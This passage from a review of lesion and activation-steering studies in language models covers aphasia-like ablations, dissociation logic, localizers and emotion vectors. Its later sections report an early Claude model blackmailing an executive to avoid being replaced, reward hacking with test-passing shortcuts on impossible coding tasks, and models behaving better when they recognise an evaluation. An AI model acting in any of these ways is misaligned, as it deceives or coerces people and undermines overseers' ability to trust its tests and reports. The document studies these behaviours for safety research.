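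Damage to feed-forward matrices produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs, and damage to attention matrices in 56.8%. The mix of symptoms also differed, with feed-forward damage more often leading to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic. One model without a gate matrix wrote little except "the, the, the". With the 21 symptom rates treated as coordinates, the distance between the average attention profile and the average feed-forward profile was 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7), about as large as the effect of one step up in severity.

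This difference remained when they matched lesions by output length, number of symptoms or how much the damage changed the next-token probabilities. In a smaller check, replacing the deleted weights with their overall mean instead of zero also changed little. But the difference is between averages, and a classifier given the profile of a single lesion could distinguish attention damage from feed-forward damage only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance.

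The symptoms that distinguish attention damage from feed-forward damage are less certain. A second scoring model, Gemma 4, also separated the two types of damage, but some of the symptom differences it found were in the opposite direction from Gemini's. A third, from the Qwen family, barely agreed with Gemini (kappa = 0.03).

The symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Semantic and syntactic symptoms peaked after damage to early layers, while sound-like errors and false starts peaked after damage around 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. The peak for sound-like errors is weak evidence because these errors occurred at an average rate of only 0.2%.

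Damaging a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model produced no detectable symptoms. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, the contrast between gate and key damage returned. With a quarter of the gate weights deleted, 41% of outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2% for the same damage to the key matrix. Other layers may have compensated for damage to a single layer, but the researchers did not measure this. The Pythia experiments in the previous section found less compensation in larger models, though on a much narrower task.

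### How human the damaged models were

The damaged models wrote much more like undamaged models than like people with aphasia. The table below gives the average rate of each symptom in free text, with AphasiaBank narratives for comparison. "Other" covers repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers.

| Source of text | Semantic | Syntactic | Fluency | Phonological | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
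| AphasiaBank | 18.3% | 17.7% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Damaged models | 4.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 33.4% |
| Intact models | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |

The lesions rarely produced the symptoms most typical of aphasia. In the full data, anomia appeared in 22.2% of AphasiaBank responses and 0.3% of the damaged models' outputs. Repetition dominates the models' profile, but most of it was present before the damage. Small models often loop when the software always picks the most probable token, and in one Gemma model the loops after gate damage disappeared when the researchers sampled tokens at random and penalized repetition. The averages also include many lesions that had almost no effect. The table is good evidence that typical damage does not make a model write like a patient, but weaker evidence about the most harmful lesions.

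Roll and colleagues also reproduced some of the resemblance that the component-level study had claimed. They compared profiles by their cosine, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated. Of the seven matrices, the gate matrix gave the best match for Broca's aphasia (0.67) and the up matrix gave the best match for Wernicke's (0.59), although the up-matrix profile was slightly closer to Broca's (0.62) than to Wernicke's. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable match was between key-matrix damage and anomic aphasia (0.81), and the key-matrix profile also resembled that of people without aphasia (0.70).

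The two studies therefore disagree less about the data than about what counts as a match. The answer "Yes" fits the Broca's label because people with Broca's aphasia give short answers. A full profile also includes dropping function words, struggling towards the right word and still conveying the content, and a one-word reply shows almost none of these features. The lesions differed too, because the component-level study damaged the parts most likely to produce a resemblance, whereas Roll and colleagues damaged every kind of matrix throughout the network. Some lesions can look more like one type of aphasia than another even if most look like neither. I would put more weight on the full profiles, because a theory of what a component does should predict which symptoms are absent as well as which appear.

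### Searching for a lesion with a chosen effect

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier for garbled text. Its five classes are speech without aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as endless loops, stray brackets and stock apologies. The researchers trained it on 259 scrambles and 2,584 AphasiaBank transcripts, in which people tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. It correctly classified 83.3% of held-out texts with no duplicate in the data, but only 38% of the Wernicke transcripts.

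They then used the classifier to search for attention heads to ablate:

1. They ablate each head alone, let the model answer, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type.
2. They ablate more and more heads in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. They restore any heads that the lesion can do without while the probability stays above 0.5.

This search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, which combined seven models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type). With 101 of its 1,600 heads ablated, Llama-2-13B-chat began its Cinderella story "to tell a tale of Ct.." but still answered that it knew the story. An earlier method, by Chengcheng Wang and colleagues, succeeded in only 2 of the 42 settings. That comparison is biased toward the new method because the same classifier guided its search and judged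 success. Two other searches that used this classifier succeeded in 25 and 23 settings, so ranking single heads seems to work well. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers, so the successes are unlikely to be just classifier errors.

The larger problem is that a successful search shows only that a lesion with the chosen effect exists, not that grammar, or any other function, is located in the ablated heads. Suppose that one in 500 arbitrary lesions produces text that looks like Broca's aphasia. If a researcher tries 1,000 lesions with independent outcomes, the chance of finding at least one such text is 1 − (499/500)^1000, or about 86%. The first step of the search alone tries 1,024 lesions, one for each head in Llama-2-7B-chat, and the later steps try combinations. The component-level study is less exposed to this problem because it ranked its components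 before examining any damaged output.

Evidence for location has to come from tests that weren't used in the search. If the heads handled grammar, ablating them should disturb grammar on other prompts and leave other abilities mostly intact. The study's results on such tests count against location. On the other story task and the free-text prompts of the Text Aphasia Battery, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in 1 of 184 scored answers. They did cause general damage. Across all successful lesions, the median number of correct short answers fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15, and the probability of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions about history and world facts typically fell by more than half.

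The lesions for different types also overlapped. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, and the total number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance. When losing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. These tests suggest that the search found combinations of generally important heads whose loss happened to produce the right kind of text on one prompt, although the paper describes its lesions as isolating language functions in "discrete structural circuits".

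### Steering towards aphasia and undoing the damage

The same researchers also produced aphasia-like text without ablating anything. They gave an intact model AphasiaBank transcripts presented as its own answers. For each type of aphasia, the steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on patients' transcripts and on control transcripts. They tried eight layers and eight strengths on one story task, kept the weakest setting that worked, and used it unchanged on six other prompts.

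This is a better test than the one the lesions passed, because the new prompts weren't used to choose the setting. The researchers counted an answer as a match for a type of aphasia if at least one of two experts labelled it as that type. Of the 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia, 44 were labelled Broca's and 9 Wernicke's. Of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's, 44 were labelled Wernicke's and 13 Broca's. The Broca and Wernicke vectors mostly pointed the same way, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, so the part that distinguishes the types is small.

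The vectors come from patients' transcripts, however, and may reflect the style of those transcripts rather than the loss of an ability, just as a person can imitate halting speech without any impairment. The researchers tested the steered models only on free text, so it is unknown whether steering also harmed comprehension or repetition.

They then tried to reverse the lesions by removing the matching steering direction from the residual stream after every layer. In 53 of 54 cases the answer no longer counted as the target type, but 52 of those 53 answers were scrambles. A classifier with only aphasia and normal speech as options would have made this look like a cure. Removing a random direction also moved 50 or 51 of the 54 answers off target. Further disturbance almost always ended the aphasia-like text but rarely restored normal speech.

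### Matching a model's errors to stroke damage

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares damaged models with brain scans. Its database covers 410 people with aphasia after a stroke, of whom 214 had usable data for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts how much damage a person has in each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors, such as related words ("goat" for "sheep") or distorted sounds ("sheeb"). The predictions were modest, explaining at best 26% of the variation in a region's damage between people for naming and 21% for sentence completion.

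They then damaged Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, as part of a system that also processes images. In one layer at a time, they replaced a share of the weights w with

w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is random noise with a mean of zero. They varied the layer, the share of weights and the amount of noise, and left out conditions in which the model made almost no errors or stopped answering. For each remaining condition they fed the model's error proportions into the human regression, which returned a predicted brain lesion. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the average lesions of five random patients.

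The similar patients gave the better match in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.07 for naming and 0.08 for sentence completion. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹², were calculated as if the conditions were independent, but many conditions differ only by slightly more noise in the same layer.

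The predicted lesion and the five similar patients both depend on the same error proportions, and the regression was trained on the same group of patients. The comparison uses no other information about the model, not even which layer the researchers damaged. Invented error proportions within the human range might therefore pass the test too. The result shows that the regression makes sensible predictions for errors like those of patients, but it provides little evidence about how Vicuna is organized.

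Fridriksson and colleagues are similarly cautious about another finding. When the damaged model made errors of meaning, the regression predicted damage in the brain's ventral language pathway, and when it made errors of sound, the regression predicted damage in the dorsal pathway, as in patients. They note that this pattern may come from the human data used to fit the regression. They also say that the alignment is behavioural and leaves open whether the model's internal organization resembles the brain's. As a more direct test, they propose finding the damage to the model that best reproduces a given patient's errors. This would bring the model's layers into the comparison, because researchers could check whether patients with semantic deficits consistently match damage in the middle layers and patients with phonological deficits match damage elsewhere.

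## Whether a selective deficit shows separate mechanisms

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage impairs one task and spares another, as when a lesion disturbs a model's grammar but leaves its arithmetic intact. This could mean that different parts handle the two tasks, but the same pattern can also arise if both tasks use one part and the impaired task needs more of it. The table gives invented scores for two tasks that share a single resource.

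| Resource left after damage | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 95% |
| 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |

A lesion that leaves 60% of the resource intact hardly affects the easy task but ruins the hard one, even though no part of this system serves only the hard task.

A double dissociation is meant to rule out the explanation that both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose lesion A leaves scores of 95% on the easy task and 60% on the hard one, while lesion B leaves 60% and 90%. If both tasks depended on one resource, the easy scores would imply that A left more of it than B, and the hard scores would imply that A left less. A single resource therefore can't explain the effects of both lesions. This argument doesn't require knowing how hard the tasks are, only that having more of the resource never lowers a score.

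### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Damage that impairs a hard task but spares an easy one does not show that different parts handle the two tasks. The classic counterexamples come from small neural networks. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to turn written words into patterns of meaning, then damaged it to model deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder in which a person may read "river" as "ocean". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) recounts that the damaged network made both visual errors and errors of meaning, as patients do.

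People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one patient, known as CAV, showed the reverse. Both patterns can arise in a network without two separate stores of words, although together they look like evidence for such stores. In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) built a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings and gave abstract words fewer semantic features than concrete ones. Most lesions harmed abstract words more, but severe damage within the semantic system harmed concrete words more.

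The reversal comes from connections that clean up a distorted pattern by pulling it towards the nearest known meaning. Concrete words have more features, so they benefit more from this clean-up. It therefore corrects them more often when the damage is elsewhere, but they are also affected more when the clean-up itself fails.

Dissociations are still useful. The network did have parts with different roles, and a network with only one resource could not have produced the crossed deficits. But it would have been a mistake to name the parts after the tasks. A double dissociation rules out some theories, and any remaining theory has to explain why each lesion has the effect it does.

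### Finding language units with a localizer

Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions with a localizer, a short experiment that compares a condition requiring some ability with a closely matched condition that does not. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives the example of a localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, which compares stories about false beliefs with stories about pictures containing false information.

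AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localizer to models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. A unit was one number in the activation after one layer, which gives 131,072 units in a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They ranked the units by how reliably each responded more to sentences than to non-words, then set the top-ranked ones to zero in ten models.

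Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after the top 1% of units were removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after the same number of random units were removed. Removing only the top 0.125% caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, while removing as many random units had little effect.

The benchmarks tested only language, so the study does not show even a single dissociation between language and other abilities. Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, said in an EPFL news article (Peterse, 2025) that the team had not tested other abilities but that the damaged model probably still had them. The paper, however, concludes that a brain-like dissociation is not evident, because a model that can't understand its input can't do any task posed in words. A text-only model can't be given a puzzle in pictures, as a person with aphasia can.

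Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the localizer found outlier units rather than a language network. A few units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them can wreck the whole model. The ranking weakens this objection because it divided each unit's difference by its variability, so a unit could not rank highly just by having large values. But the selected units may still have included some outliers, and random units are a poor control for that. A better control would be units with values of similar size that don't prefer sentences.

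AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for demanding reasoning and for theory of mind. The expected deficits appeared in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

### Formal and functional competence

Hanna and colleagues set out to test the argument of *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which divides linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. The paper defines formal competence through the computations that the human language network performs, such as those for grammar and word forms. Functional competence is the use of language to achieve something, which may require reasoning, knowledge of the world or an understanding of other people. In the brain, these abilities rely largely on regions outside the language network.

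Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models with between two and eight billion parameters. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task almost by itself. To test a circuit for verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are", the circuit was enough to do the task. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they kept the smallest circuit they found that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

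They first measured overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks, and 0.11 for two functional tasks or for one of each. So the formal circuits were not clearly part of one language system. Narrower groups of tasks may share more. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a localizer and found common units for different types of agreement (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*).

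Hanna and colleagues then asked how well one task's circuit could do another task. They measured this cross-task faithfulness as

F = (m_C − m_∅)/(m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance, m_C is the performance with only the circuit intact, and m_∅ is the performance with everything corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between the groups. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, the formal tasks formed a group of their own.

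This is evidence for some separation, but recovery was also low between tasks in the same group. A typical circuit for one formal task recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another, so most of what each task needed was specific to that task.

### Crossed ablations across 46 tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far for a double dissociation. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to each task and selected the top 0.1% for each. They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different task.

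The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons ablated, its other tasks | Its neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The deficits in language and formal reasoning showed the crossed pattern that a double dissociation requires. The social results showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant in either direction. Average accuracy before the damage was similar in all four domains (81% to 85%).

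The sizes of these drops depend on the value that replaces each neuron's activation. Han and colleagues used the neuron's activation on a version of the problem with a different answer, which corresponds to the dose λ = −1 in Ahmad and colleagues' work. This inverts the signal instead of removing it. With mean ablation in one 32-billion-parameter model, the drop within language shrank from 19.6 to 6.2 points and the drop within formal reasoning from 32.9 to 8.0. The drops in other domains stayed below one point, so the dissociation remained, though the deficits were much smaller.

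The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. In the same model, ablating the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 18.3 points in the same domain and about 2 points in other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points respectively. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while larger sets include many neurons used in several domains. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found less separation, since their circuits had to preserve most of a task's performance. Their models were also smaller, which may be another reason.

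The domains may also be narrower than their names suggest. Five of the eight language tasks involve choosing between a singular and a plural form, so neurons that track grammatical number could produce much of the language result. Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording explained the shared neurons. They found that neuron overlap carried information beyond similarity of meaning, and that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. Neither check separates grammatical number from language in general.

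### Shared and language-specific lesions

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for a dissociation between languages. They further trained six models on English, Chinese and French novels and scored each weight by multiplying its size by its accumulated gradients. The "core" lesion deleted the 1% of weights with the highest total score across the three languages. Three other lesions each deleted the 1% of weights whose importance was most specific to one language.

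The measure of damage was how well a model's final activations predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. A random ablation served as a control, so deleting weights was probably not harmful in itself.

But the core lesion also destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than guessing at random from the vocabulary. Almost any damage this severe might make the activations useless for predicting brain scans, so the result provides little evidence for a shared language system in particular. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose comparing lesions that cause the same overall loss of language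 ability.

The language-specific lesions are more informative because each can serve as a control for the others. In Cui and colleagues' example model, each lesion weakened predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English lesion also affected French speakers more than Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected English speakers more than Chinese speakers. This suggests that the languages rely to different degrees on overlapping sets of weights, which can produce crossed deficits without a separate module for each language.

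### A missing component as an exact lesion

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages. They used LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures but writes tokens and has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They treated this absence like a lesion whose extent they knew exactly.

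Researchers predicted that damaging LLaVA would cause errors of meaning on the same pictures that cause them in people with aphasia. They expected no such match for two kinds of error that depend on sound: real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it. They added random noise to LLaVA's weights and compared about 37 million of its naming attempts with 88 patients' answers to the same 175 pictures.

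The rank correlation across pictures was statistically significant for errors of meaning (0.32), but not for similar-sounding words (0.11) or unrelated invented words (0.08). Five other categories, including correct answers and failures to respond, had significant correlations between 0.35 and 0.50.

The results fit the prediction, but the contrast between the two kinds of error is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap (0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words), and finding that only one correlation is significant does not show that the two differ. The correlation for similar-sounding words was 0.27 in the layer where it was strongest. Errors that were invented words resembling the target also correlated (0.35), although they too involve sound. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty of the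 pictures, which could also explain many of the other correlations.

LLaVA has no component trained on speech sounds, but it also differs from a person in many other ways. An ordinary lesion study compares a damaged model with the same model intact. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, which is to add a component trained on speech sounds and see whether the missing correlation appears. This would be a much stronger test than comparing LLaVA with a person.

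### Controls for a dissociation

Lesions of equal size can do very different amounts of harm. Researchers can therefore adjust the sizes of two lesions until both reduce general performance equally, as measured by, for example, perplexity on ordinary text, and then compare their effects on particular tasks. Testing several sizes also shows whether a dissociation holds only at one level of severity, as the reversal in Plaut and Shallice's network did.

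As in the aphasia studies, random lesions are a weak control. A stricter control is to ablate components that are equally important for an unrelated task. Han and colleagues came close to this by comparing the top-ranked neurons from different domains.

Matching two tasks on accuracy before a lesion doesn't ensure that they are equally sensitive to damage. In the table of invented scores, the two tasks start only three points apart but are 35 points apart after moderate damage. Researchers can measure that sensitivity by testing both tasks under the same graded, untargeted damage, or they can look for lesions that produce opposite deficits.

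As the searches for aphasia-like lesions showed, researchers should judge a lesion on tasks that they did not use to choose it, and those tasks should differ enough from the originals. If ablating neurons chosen for subject-verb agreement also disrupts other singular and plural forms, the neurons may track grammatical number. If it also disrupts the choice of a category name, such as "gems" after a list of gemstones, but leaves arithmetic intact, the case for calling them language neurons is stronger.

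## Steering: changing behaviour by adding a direction to the activations

In a well-known example of steering from 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a direction in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model began to talk about the bridge, and a public demonstration became known as Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these first experiments as qualitative, because the researchers only looked at whether the output changed in intuitive ways. That is enough to notice a model constantly bringing up a bridge, but a small change in how often a model flatters its users is much harder to measure.

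### What a good steering experiment contains

*How Far Can You Steer?* is a good example of careful design. It covers four models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The examples of each behaviour fell into three separate sets, one for building the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. The strengths ranged from −2 to +2, and the chosen setting stayed fixed once the final test began. The effect held up in the final test, where steering shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.125 on the second set.

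The study compared these effects with those of three control vectors. The first was a random vector of the same length. The second was computed from the same examples with their positive and negative labels randomly swapped. The third was a random vector scaled until it disturbed next-word predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. All three had average effects near zero, so neither the steering vector's length nor the general disturbance it causes explains the result.

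Random directions sometimes change behaviour too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories, and a random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the first strength, steering towards social events with the real vector raised the rate by 17.1 points compared with no steering, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. Compared with the random direction, the changes were +23.7 and −17.8, so whether steering towards or away looks more effective depends on the baseline. The study used only one random direction, and a different one might have moved the rate the other way, so it is better to test several.

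A vector derived from multiple-choice questions may push towards a particular answer symbol as well as towards a behaviour, and comparing it with random vectors won't reveal this. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested for this by reversing how the answers were encoded. The standardised advantage over random vectors fell from 4.94 to zero, so much of the original effect depended on the answer format.

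Researchers also have to check that steering hasn't damaged the model's other abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* allowed a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Under the 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. The lower figure may partly reflect strict confidence bounds rather than real damage. But settings chosen under the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on school mathematics problems, which were not among the three tests.

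Measuring the behaviour at several positive and negative values of the steering strength α gives a dose-response curve. Even three values can be informative. The table gives average scores for free text from the same study. Another language model rated the texts from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
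| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose or fell depending on the sign of the vector, as expected if the direction matters. Hallucination increased with either sign, as expected if any disturbance makes a model less accurate. If the experiment had tested only positive strengths, the increase in hallucination would have looked like successful steering.

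A fuller curve also shows where the effect starts and where the text becomes incoherent. It does not show how the vector produces the effect, because a smooth curve could arise if the vector changes a decision or if it makes certain words steadily more likely. It also does not show that the model uses the direction on ordinary text.

### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how representations of emotion affect Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built their vectors in four steps:

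1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
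4. They found the directions that accounted for half of the variation on emotionally neutral text, and removed these from every vector.

The last step reduces the influence of features unrelated to emotion, although the main findings also held without it.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken the painkiller Tylenol, and only the number of milligrams varies. As the dose becomes dangerous, the activation just before the model's reply moves towards "afraid" and away from "calm". In another test, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers show no systematic difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the vector seems to respond to the danger of the dose.

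The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that would amount to a lasting mood. They also tried eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. The values at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before the reply (r = 0.11), which predicted the reply's emotional content well (r = 0.87).

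To measure preferences, the researchers gave the model every ordered pair from a list of 64 activities and asked it to choose one from each. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

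They then steered only on the words describing half of the activities. The added vector was half as long as the average activation at that layer (a strength of 0.5). The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, this means that a steered activity that had been evenly matched with an unsteered one would now win 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

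The pattern across all 35 vectors they tested is better evidence than these two examples. The more strongly an emotion correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more steering with it changed preference in the same direction (r = 0.85). If steering only disturbed the model in a general way, it would not raise some scores and lower others in the predicted order, so the vectors serve as controls for one another. But the steering was strong, and the researchers applied it to the description of the activity. It may have changed how the model understood the activity, much as adding the word "blissful" to the prompt would.

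### Blackmail and reward hacking

Some steering experiments measure misconduct. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering, across a set of similar scenarios. The released model rarely behaves this way.

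The "desperate" vector became active when the model read desperate emails from other people, and again when it considered its own situation and decided on blackmail. Adding this vector increased the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

Interpreting a dose-response curve requires reading the model's outputs, as the anger vector shows. A moderate dose increased blackmail, but at a high dose the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail count doesn't include this disclosure, so a bend in the curve could easily be mistaken for better behaviour.

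The other test used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work in general. Researchers call this reward hacking. Adding the "desperate" direction made it more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common.

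When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model's text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, and someone who read only the text might have noticed nothing unusual. Desperate-sounding words did not appear in those cases, which suggests that the vector did more than make such words more likely.

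"Desperate" and "calm" differ in more than desperation, so their opposite effects could come partly from a broader difference, such as how pleasant the emotions are. Pleasantness can't be the whole explanation, because reducing "nervous", which is also unpleasant, made blackmail more common. The effects also may not carry over to other models. Anthropic found that amplifying negative emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reduced destructive actions.

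### A replication on Gemma

*Gemotions* repeated much of the study on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, using a compressed version that fits on one graphics card. A Gemini model wrote its 171,000 stories, whereas Claude had written its own. The vectors had a similar structure. The main axis of variation ran from pleasant to unpleasant emotions, as in Claude, and near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had almost the same direction. The second axis mostly reflected the intensity of an emotion in Claude, but in Gemma it separated hostile emotions from peaceful ones.

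The steering results are much weaker evidence. Each condition had 100 trials of the blackmail scenario at a single strength of 0.05.

| Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| No steering | 86% |
| "Calm" added | 82% |

The steered rates fall in the predicted order, but none differs clearly from the 86% baseline. *Gemotions* takes the 9-point spread, from 82% to 91%, as proof of causal influence, but a gap that large would be expected about 6% of the time if the two conditions had the same true rate. The experiment also had no random direction for comparison, and the high baseline left little room for an increase. The replication supports the finding about how emotion vectors are organised, but leaves their effect on blackmail in Gemma uncertain.

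### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, describes an attempt to check for this by steering. The researchers used 100 artificial scenarios in which Claude could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Claude's output mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of the scenarios, and it did not misbehave in any of them.

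The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions, each tending to respond to one kind of content. One of these features responded to fake or suspicious content. The other four vectors were differences between the activations on two prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token position.

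In each case the model mentioned tests less often. With some vectors it also misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Subtracting ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones caused no misconduct. This is a stricter control than a random vector, because the random features also correspond to content the model processes. But the control does not match the four vectors made from prompts, whose lengths varied.

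Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled, but the classifier could miss bad reasoning in fluent text. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that the vector may simply have impaired its reasoning. Misconduct rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in those about financial crime. In the original scenarios it never exceeded 11%, the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Recognising a test therefore probably explains some of the newer model's good conduct, but not all of it.

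It is hard to know whether a steered model acts as it would outside a test, because there is usually no record of the same situation in real use. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to add type hints, which are optional notes about data types in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment, even though the steering vector came from the model before this training. This shows that the method can work when the correct behaviour is known, at least for a harmless habit.

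### Information that researchers can read but not use for steering

A direction can carry information about a prompt without giving researchers control over the model's answer. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for such a case using a finding from behavioural economics. People often take more risk after a loss on paper, hoping to win the money back, and less risk after settling the loss.

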